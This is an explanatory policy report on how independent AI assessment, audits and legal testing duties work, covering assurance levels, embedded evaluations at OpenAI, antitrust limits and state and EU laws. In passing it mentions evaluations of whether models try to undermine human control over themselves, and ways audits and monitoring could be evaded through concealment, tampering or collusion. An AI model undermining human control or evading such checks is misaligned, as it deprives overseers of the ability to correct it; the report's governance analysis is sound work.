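The comparison with credit rating agencies is weaker on funding, because philanthropy pays for part of AI assessment. But it may understate the problem of access. An agency that lost one bank's business could still rate many others, whereas an assessor that lost one leading AI developer could no longer examine a large part of the field. Bond ratings are also eventually tested, since borrowers either repay or default. If an assessor wrongly concludes that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon, the mistake may go undiscovered for years.

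AI assessors' incentives would become more like those of credit rating agencies if governments or insurers began to require a favourable assessment. Many investors needed high ratings to satisfy rules on what they could buy, so a lenient rating was valuable even to a buyer who doubted it. Today, an AI company that dislikes its assessor can often go without one. If it needed a certificate to sell its model, it would have more reason to look for a lenient assessor.

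Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to direct payment, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the whole industry. They found little evidence on which works best, so they recommend research rather than a particular option. An insurer has a strong reason to accurately estimate the losses it covers, but less reason to care about harm its policy excludes. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund run by an independent non-profit, with criteria for who qualifies as an assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would provide both accreditation and funding.

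Paying assessors from a common fund keeps an unwelcome finding from affecting their next fee. But if the company can still pick its assessor from the approved list, it can pick the most lenient one. It would be better for the fund to assign the assessor, with a guarantee that the company would give that assessor access.

### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that auditors examine a developer's safety and security practices as a whole. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Auditors would study the company's models, its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which assess AI companies and could gain work if auditing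 spread.

The argument for such a broad audit is that a correct finding about one product can give a false picture of the company. The bank's public chatbot might pass every test while an internal assistant with access to more accounts goes unexamined. The bank might connect the chatbot to a new payment tool the week after the audit. Or a thief might copy the underlying model from a poorly protected server and run it without the safeguards the auditors tested.

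Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system, its written reasoning and some internal documents | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
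| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Parts of the inner workings of key systems, safety records and past incidents, plus staff interviews | Problems outside the samples and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and internal messages about safety | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
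| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January, they thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible, but that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if large investments began soon.

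The scheme requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor at AAL-3 and above, but not at the lower levels. At AAL-2, auditors would need several sources of income, and staff moving between auditors and the companies would face waiting periods. At AAL-1, auditors would mainly have to disclose their conflicts of interest. The two levels that companies could adopt soon therefore allow an arrangement like the one that failed in credit ratings. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger and wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors.

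### Keeping an audit from becoming a checklist

An auditor who only checks for the right documents can certify a dangerous company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose keeping the goals of an audit stable while letting auditors choose their own methods, follow unexpected leads and attack systems without a fixed script. Auditors would set their main questions and measures of success before seeing the results, so that they could not loosen their standards afterwards.

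Each certificate would state the model version and safeguards it covered, and would lapse or drop to a lower level after a major change. The bank's certificate, for example, would need review as soon as the chatbot could make payments. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it.

Letting auditors choose their methods also makes it easier for a company to shop for a lenient one. The proposed remedy is a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron and similar scandals. The new body could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw an auditor's accreditation if the work was poor. The government would give final approval to its standards, and many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. The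 planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also certify auditors, but it would answer to the companies those auditors examine.

### Separating three jobs

The Council on Foreign Relations article, published in July 2026, proposes addressing conflicts of interest by assigning specifications, testing infrastructure and model evaluation to separate groups. It criticises FINRA-style proposals for relying on the make-up of a board, whose public members may develop conflicts over time.

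| Job | Who might do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | A process that companies can't influence with their money | Neutral sources outside the industry |
| Testing infrastructure | An engineering body such as MLCommons | AI companies |
| Evaluation | Public-interest institutions such as RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group | Separate funding, with no source specified |

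Under this arrangement, a group of banks could pay for software that tests chatbots, but not for deciding how many leaks were acceptable. The companies would also sign multi-year agreements that tied funding to model access, including access to systems they use only internally. A company could not then quietly withdraw either after a critical report.

The separation would probably be less complete in practice than in principle. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that the choice of testing software can greatly change a model's score, so whoever builds the infrastructure can influence the findings without changing the specifications. Evaluators would need the right to inspect the software and change its settings. Neutral funding is also hard to find. Government funding may come with political pressure, and the complaints about effective altruism show that philanthropic funding isn't always accepted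 as neutral either.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes reserving seats for public-interest groups and protecting funding for work on privacy and other rights. This should help keep the companies' concerns from determining what evaluators look for.

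### Cost, scarce experts and security

A large developer can afford a $1 million audit, but the expense could keep a start-up from launching a product. Brundage and colleagues leave open exactly which companies should face which level. A levy based on revenue could reduce the financial burden on small companies, but their staff would still have to answer questions and find documents.

Expertise is harder to acquire quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety assessment, including 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Apollo later assigned six people to OpenAI, which would have been at least 30 per cent of its estimated assessment staff, though Apollo may have grown since. Academics could fill some gaps, and the Council on Foreign Relations article suggests scholarships in return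 for a period of service. The conflict-of-interest rules it proposes are meant to make evaluation a career rather than a step towards a job at an AI company.

Security is the companies' best reason for limiting access, because each outsider who can see an unreleased model is another person a spy might bribe or impersonate. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) supports outside assessment to confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate", which leaves the developer a lot of discretion. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's offices on monitored computers, and that only a few of them see the most sensitive material. Software that lets each side run tests without seeing the other's secrets has worked in trials with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. An arbitrator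 could help decide which restrictions protect security and which mainly protect the company.

### How assessors work now

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary customers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Assessments with special access rarely lasted more than a few weeks, and some took only days. Some companies did not name their assessors, and many would not promise to keep evaluation questions out of their training data. Companies signed a confidential contract with each assessor, so outsiders could seldom tell who controlled the report.

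Terms improved in 2026, at least for a few organisations. Companies could not veto METR's public report, although they had that power with some of its earlier evaluations. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small corrections and additions in response. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outsiders to work inside the company under a new programme. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some of the terms.

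| Assessor | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | One month, February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, their raw reasoning and information about internal monitoring | No company could veto the report, but each could redact its own information |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Four months, announced in November 2026 | Six staff, with defined access to training, evaluations and internal use | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits of the work |
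| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks, announced in November 2026 | Staff on site, reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Findings for both OpenAI and the public |

METR's exercise was about as long as an AAL-1 audit but covered four companies and included some of the internal information expected at AAL-2. Apollo's is long enough for AAL-2 but examines a narrower question, whether models try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors. Apollo also has the right to explain the limits of its exercise, which is especially useful because readers can then tell whether Apollo searched and found nothing or OpenAI did not allow the search.

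The OpenAI programme still falls short of the pledge its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the commitments it made at the White House, which may well be true because those were weaker.

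Government testers aren't paid by the companies they assess, but they usually still need the company's permission. When Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, UK AISI was the only assessor outside the United States with access to it, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Within a week, AISI published a warning that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. This shows that an outside assessor can publish serious findings quickly, but the warning supported Anthropic's own decision not to release the model. Publishing such a warning about a model that Anthropic was about to launch would be a much harder test of AISI's independence.

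## What a company loses when it breaks a voluntary standard

Even a warning that an assessor publishes in full changes little if the company can release the model anyway. Rosenbacke and colleagues find that at most laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. Without a regulator, any penalty has to come from customers, competitors, insurers or investors, or from general laws against deception.

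| Penalty | Who imposes it | Does it exist for AI developers in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad publicity | Journalists, campaigners and the public | Yes |
| Expulsion from an industry body | The other members | Not in practice |
| Lost contracts | Customers, including governments | Partly, since a buyer can demand testing but no common requirement exists |
| Refused or dearer insurance | Insurers | Partly, mainly for businesses that use AI |
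| Removal from a stock exchange | The exchange | Only as a proposal |
| Legal action over a false promise | Consumer and securities agencies, investors | Yes, under general law |

### Publicity and lost contracts

Anyone can punish a company with bad publicity, but only for breaches that come to light. In a September 2026 letter to the leaders of the US Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause accused leading AI companies of breaking the public's trust "time and again". The coalition also complained that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies follow even their own commitments.

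Companies that look for problems can get the worst publicity. Anthropic made headlines by searching its transcripts for break-ins, and a company that never searched would have avoided that attention. A standard could require every member to search its logs, so that diligent companies would not stand out.

Customers can punish a breach more directly if their contracts provide for it. The hypothetical bank could require its supplier to follow a named red-teaming standard, hand over the results and refund the fee if it doesn't. The bank could then enforce the promise in court, but nobody else could. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a stronger contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a system.

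Governments could do the same on a larger scale. A new American weapon has to pass procurement standards, safety reviews and independent testing before it is deployed. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* finds no equivalent for AI, although the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work. The paper adds that legal protections written for makers of traditional weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail, so the terms of the purchase matter more.

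Losing that $200 million might not change a large developer's mind. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $140 million a day, so $200 million would cover less than a day and a half. The actual payment schedule may be quite different, and a government's refusal to buy could frighten off other customers. But a company with commitments this large has a strong reason to keep releasing models, and a modest penalty won't outweigh it.

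### Expulsion and the competition-law limit

Expulsion from an industry body is a penalty only if membership is valuable. A developer expelled from the Frontier Model Forum would lose some shared research and a little prestige, but it could still sell its models and would no longer be bound by the Forum's rules. Some of the largest AI companies also rent out data centres, so the other members could make expulsion more damaging by agreeing to cut off the developer's computing power, though such an agreement would risk breaking competition law.

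In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone can normally refuse to deal with a developer it considers reckless, but competitors who agree to refuse together may be organising an illegal boycott, even if they are worried about safety. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), the maker of a gas burner complained that the gas industry's association had denied it a seal of approval after tests that its competitors influenced, and that gas companies had then refused to supply gas for the burner. The Supreme Court held that this conduct, if proved, would break the law. An AI standards body would face much the same complaint if it failed a model made by a competitor of its members and those members then withheld computing power from that competitor.

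In 1978 the Court also rejected the argument that competition is itself unsafe. An engineers' association had used it to defend a ban on competitive bidding, fearing that low prices would produce dangerous buildings. Laboratories that agreed to delay their models because the race was too fast would have to show that their case was different from the engineers'. European law is even more explicit. The EU's treaties forbid agreements that limit "technical development", although companies can claim an exemption for agreements that benefit consumers enough.

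Competition law can permit an industry body with fair procedures. In 1985 the Supreme Court decided that a buying cooperative had not automatically broken the law by expelling a member, because the cooperative might have no power over the market. The Court had earlier ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for ordering members to cut a broker's telephone lines without telling him why or hearing his side. So the Standards Authority would be at less legal risk if it published objective tests, told a developer what it was accused of and let it appeal to people who did not work for its competitors. A 2004 statute limits the damages qualifying standards organisations can face, but it doesn't protect the companies taking part. Those companies would probably want a statute or a public supervisor before jointly refusing to deal with a developer.

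There are good reasons not to waive antitrust limits altogether. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three carmakers had technology that could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete on it. AI companies that share a common test could likewise end up doing no more than it requires.

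### Insurance

An insurer can charge a careless company more without consulting other insurers. Suppose an insurer thinks a bank's chatbot has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a £10 million loss if the bank tests it properly, and a 6 per cent chance if it doesn't. The expected annual loss is £200,000 with testing and £600,000 without. If the premium reflects that difference, the bank saves £400,000 a year on insurance by testing, which would easily pay for a £150,000 red-teaming exercise.

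The calculation depends on the insurer knowing that tested chatbots leak less. Motor insurers have decades of claims to learn from, whereas an AI product may change several times during one policy. Some specialists insure AI anyway. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up launched in 2025, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. Several conventional insurers have instead moved to exclude AI from ordinary policies, however careful the customer is.

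Insurance is less promising for the worst harms from frontier models. A catastrophe could cost more than any insurer could pay and more than the developer owns. The developer would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, so it has little financial reason to insure against the damages it couldn't pay. A law could require developers to buy insurance, but the penalty would then no longer be part of a voluntary system.

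### Promises that prove false

A company can get into legal trouble for making a false promise, even if it made the promise voluntarily. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was 53 per cent accurate in an independent test on general text. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support, but it paid no fine.

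The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek a fine if the company later breaches the resulting order. In 2012, Facebook settled a case over its privacy promises by agreeing to such an order. Seven years later, it paid $5 billion, a serious penalty even for a large technology company, to settle charges that it had breached the order.

How easily an agency can prove deception depends on the company's wording. If the bank says that five outsiders tested its chatbot for ten days, and only two did, it has made a false statement of fact. If the bank says that it intends to test every update, an agency may have to show that the bank did not intend to when it said so. A promise to test "as appropriate" gives an agency almost nothing to disprove. Lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer the vague phrases common in many safety frameworks, and a company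 that fears a lawsuit may publish less. A standard could counter this by prescribing exact statements that every member must make.

Investors may also begin to put pressure on AI companies. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, and shareholders can bring claims against a listed company that misled them about something important. Digital Policy Alert's *Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Investor Advisory Committee adopted recommendation* records a December 2025 proposal to make companies that issue securities disclose how their boards oversee AI. Investors would then learn who was responsible for AI, but not whether a model had passed its tests.

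### The Long-Term Stock Exchange's proposal

A stock exchange could make AI safeguards a condition of listing. The Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE), an American exchange founded by the entrepreneur Eric Ries, has filed such a plan with the SEC. According to its press release (*Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC*, Traders Magazine, 1 December 2026), the plan includes annual independent examinations of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting.

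An exchange's listing rules bind only the companies that list there. LTSE acknowledged this when it proposed an earlier rule requiring companies to publish five policies on matters such as long-term strategy and executive pay. It argued in the Federal Register's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change To Adopt Rule 14.425* (2019) that companies that disliked the rule could list elsewhere. The first two companies to list on LTSE were Twilio and Asana, according to Fortune's *Silicon Valley's Long-Term Stock Exchange finally lists its first companies* (2021). Both companies sell business software and do not develop frontier models.

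The proposal also needs the SEC's approval. For the 2019 rule, the SEC had 45 days from publication to approve the proposal or open proceedings on whether to reject it, and could extend that to 90 days. If the SEC published the AI proposal in mid-December 2026, the first deadline would fall at the end of January 2027. Full proceedings could delay a decision until about mid-August 2027.

The SEC has been moving away from requiring outside checks. In May 2026 it proposed to exempt most listed companies from hiring an outside auditor to test their financial safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026). It might still accept LTSE's rule more readily than a mandatory check, because no company has to list there.

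This freedom also weakens the penalty. LTSE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the exchange currently supports only dual listings, so a company must already be listed on another exchange, such as Nasdaq, and stay listed there. If LTSE removed a company for failing its AI examination, investors could keep trading the shares under the same symbol. The company would lose a mark of good conduct but not its access to the market. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to list on another exchange before they could volunteer.

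A similar rule on a major exchange would be much harder to avoid, but exchanges compete for listings and several are loosening their terms. *IPOs* (2026), a post on a website for company lawyers, reports that the New York Stock Exchange wants to give newly listed companies five years instead of one to set up an internal audit function. *Texas Stock Exchange Sets IPO Rules to Challenge NYSE and Nasdaq* (2026), from Advisor Perspectives, reports that the new exchange plans to allow more freedom over shares with extra voting rights. If only one exchange required AI examinations, it might lose listings to the others. In 2002 Congress avoided this problem for audit committees by having the SEC make every exchange require them.

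The value of LTSE's plan would also depend on what the examiners check. LTSE proposed to enforce its 2019 rule by making sure each company had addressed every required element and published its policies. A similar AI examination could confirm that the bank had a red-teaming policy without finding out whether the chatbot leaked. Even so, public examinations by outsiders would give journalists, customers and the FTC better evidence than they have now.

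### A chemical industry code without penalties

Other industries have also tried voluntary rules that carried no penalties in practice. After a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, and they reported on their own progress. The association could expel a company for ignoring the codes, but it did not do so in the programme's first decade.

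King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used a federal register to which factories must report toxic emissions, whether or not their owners belong to the programme. The data covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

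The study's explanation is that weak performers could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. The study was not an experiment, and companies that joined may have differed from others in ways the data did not capture. But the results are hard to reconcile with the hope that shared values and peer pressure are enough.

The programme did better on accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership cut accidents by about 69 per cent, or roughly three a year for every 100 plants. One plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own factory, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. If the same holds for AI, voluntary rules should work better against a leak that drives away a developer's customers than against harms that fall mainly on other people.

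Like the early chemical programme, AI self-regulation has no announced penalties. It does not clearly share the programme's problem of the worst performers joining first, since Frontier Model Forum members scored well above other companies on the White House commitments. But xAI, which received a failing grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index, signed the Joint Commitment, so a broad code may attract weak performers too. AI also lacks a register like the one King and Lenox used, in which members and non-members report the same facts. Without one, it would be hard to tell whether the Standards Authority had achieved anything.

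### The nuclear operators' institute

Supporters of self-regulation have a much better precedent in nuclear power. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and all of them joined. INPO sends specialists to inspect each plant roughly every two years, then rates it. The ratings are confidential, but INPO discusses them at meetings of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers.

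*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how this worked and takes its title from the operators' fear that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them. Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Not all of the drop was due to INPO, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and an operator loses money whenever a reactor stops.

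The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, relied on the NRC, the federal regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked once the plant needed the NRC's consent to reopen.

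Insurance added to the pressure, because the operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

Like the nuclear industry, the AI industry has few companies, and they fear to some extent that one disaster could hurt them all. But AI developers have no regulator with the power to shut them down and no insurer that insists on membership. They also compete far more fiercely. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers. An AI laboratory that revealed a weakness, or a clever way to fix one, would help a direct competitor.

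INPO's secrecy also makes it an awkward model for public trust. Operators could be frank because the inspectors' reports stayed private, so the industry held its members accountable but outsiders saw little of the process. People living near a plant could still rely on the NRC's public findings, but people affected by a frontier model would have no equivalent if an AI body kept its ratings secret.

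### When self-policing is more than symbolic

Environmental law offers evidence on which companies keep a promise to police themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives or reduces penalties for companies that find, promptly report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They treated a site's decision to report its own violations as a commitment to self-regulate, and checked whether its compliance then improved.

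Sites were more likely to keep their commitment to self-regulate when inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had volunteered without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep it. A possible explanation for the findings on inspection and threats is that managers want to do the right thing but need to know that competitors can't get away with doing less. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can add to traditional enforcement but can't replace it.

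No federal inspectorate watches American AI developers in this way, so a careful laboratory has little assurance that its competitors face the same scrutiny. The comparison is loose, because a factory inspector can measure emissions against a legal limit, while AI has few agreed limits. The finding about poor compliers is still a warning for the planned Authority, because joining would probably do least to change the developers with the weakest safety records, who may be the ones outsiders most want it to recruit.

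## How legal duties to test and report work, and what they have achieved

A law applies to every company with the kind of model it covers, including developers with weak safety records that decline to join a standards body. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for the most powerful AI models. The EU and California laws are in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

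| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | The same thresholds as California |
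| Main duties | Evaluate and attack-test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments at release, report incidents | Largely the same as California | The same as California, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general | An office in the Department of Financial Services and the attorney general | The state emergency agency, the attorney general and an auditor the developer hires |
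| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
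| In force | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |

### The EU's duty to attack-test

The EU's AI Act is the most explicit about red teaming. A company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk (a danger of large-scale harm) must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". It must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission can extend these duties to a model below the Act's computing threshold if it is as capable as those above it.

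The Act doesn't specify how long a test should last or what result should stop a release. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission, with comments from about a thousand participants, including developers. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to examine at least four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept, tests the model, and sends the AI Office a report explaining why the model is safe enough to release. It normally also has to use independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

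Signing the code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show the AI Office in some other way that it does. A company that stays out of the planned Standards Authority would face no such requirement.

The code lets each company set its own level of acceptable risk, much as the voluntary frameworks do. However, the Commission can disagree, and the Act lets it demand documents, test the model itself or through appointed experts, and order the company to restrict the model or take it off the market. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

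Companies send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office, and the code calls for published summaries only where they would help to assess or reduce a risk. The EU has created a regulator with real powers, but outsiders will find it hard to tell how well it does its job.

### California's enforceable promises

California relies more on publication. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, their use of outside assessors and the risks of using their own models internally. The statute does not mention red teaming or benchmarks and sets no pass mark. Because developers only have to describe their approach, one that rarely used outside assessors could arguably comply by saying so.

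The developer must then follow its own framework or risk a penalty, which is the act's main advance over the voluntary commitments. A developer that promised ten days of testing would break the law by stopping after eight, but it could lawfully have promised only one. The act therefore gives cautious developers a reason to promise less, although customers and journalists can read the framework and may notice how little it contains.

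Several clauses address weaknesses in companies' voluntary commitments. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This lets outsiders see when a company weakens a promise, though the state cannot reject a poor justification. Summaries of the risk assessments and their results are due by the day of release, so a safety report three weeks late, like Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now break the law if the model was above the threshold. Labeling a model "experimental" would not reliably exempt it, because the duty applies whenever a company lets outsiders use a new frontier model, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

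Companies may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The act also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so a customer who suspects a breach can't sue over it under the act.

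If a company found a more efficient training method, it could train a leading model below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and owe no report on it. Moving work to a later stage of training wouldn't avoid the law, because the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which the full duties begin. If the state discovered one violation in ten, a company would expect to pay at most $100,000 per violation, a third of Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for the cost of a limited audit. Penalties can add up, and a court case would bring bad publicity, but the fine alone gives a large developer little reason to spend more on testing.

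### New York and Illinois

The original bill for New York's RAISE Act was stricter than the final law. It allowed penalties of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's view that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. City & State (2025) reported that her proposed amendments were a complete rewrite, though legislative leaders strengthened them before she signed. She approved the final amendments, which bring the act into line with California's law, in March 2026.

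The final version of New York's RAISE Act has lower fines and no requirement for outside audits, but it keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also gives the Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. These powers could matter more than the size of the fines, because the department can add detail without waiting for the legislature.

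In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, dates the first audits to 2028. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed shows how the audits would work:

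1. The developer chooses an auditor with relevant expertise. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.
2. The auditor gets the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted copies of everything the developer published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explains any important deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
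4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The audit requirement would address some concerns about independence by banning developers from basing the auditor's pay on the result and making the auditor disclose conflicts of interest. But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. In the Senate's version, even the attorney general's copy of the audit report would be redacted. The audit also checks whether the developer complied with its framework, so an auditor could approve a developer that faithfully followed a weak one.

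The senate's version also requires each large developer to file a statement naming its owners and a contact for the state, and to pay part of the scheme's running costs. A developer that failed to file would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which wouldn't stop a large company from operating. The developers' fees would give the state some money for supervision that doesn't depend on the annual budget.

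### How much of the law the industry writes

These laws rely heavily on rules that companies wrote or helped to write. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The legislature largely made a voluntary practice compulsory. According to the bill's opening findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

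The planned Standards Authority could therefore give its standards legal force even though it would have no legal power itself. If a developer promised in its framework to follow the Authority's red-teaming standard, the developer would risk a penalty in California for breaking that promise. The standard would have this effect without any official's approval, so the Authority would face less supervision than FINRA does from the SEC.

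The industry also influenced the statutes. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies then weakened SB 53, at the expense of provisions on safety and liability. Some people prefer binding law because they distrust the industry, but the industry is likely to help shape that law too.

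Legal duties differ from self-regulation mostly in degree. In California, the company still writes the detailed rules and does most of the checking, but the state requires it to have rules, forbids it from lying about following them, and can impose a financial penalty for a breach. The EU goes further by giving an authority the power to examine the model and reject the company's judgement.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a conservative think tank, compares the three state laws and makes a respectable case for the lighter approach. It argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Benchmarks quickly stop being useful, which supports this argument. The argument is less persuasive for incident reports, because legislators can require a company to report that its model has broken into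 someone else's computers without predicting the next benchmark.

### Washington's rules without a statute

The federal government has no comparable law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rejected any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. The commentator Conner calls the resulting arrangement licensing in practice.

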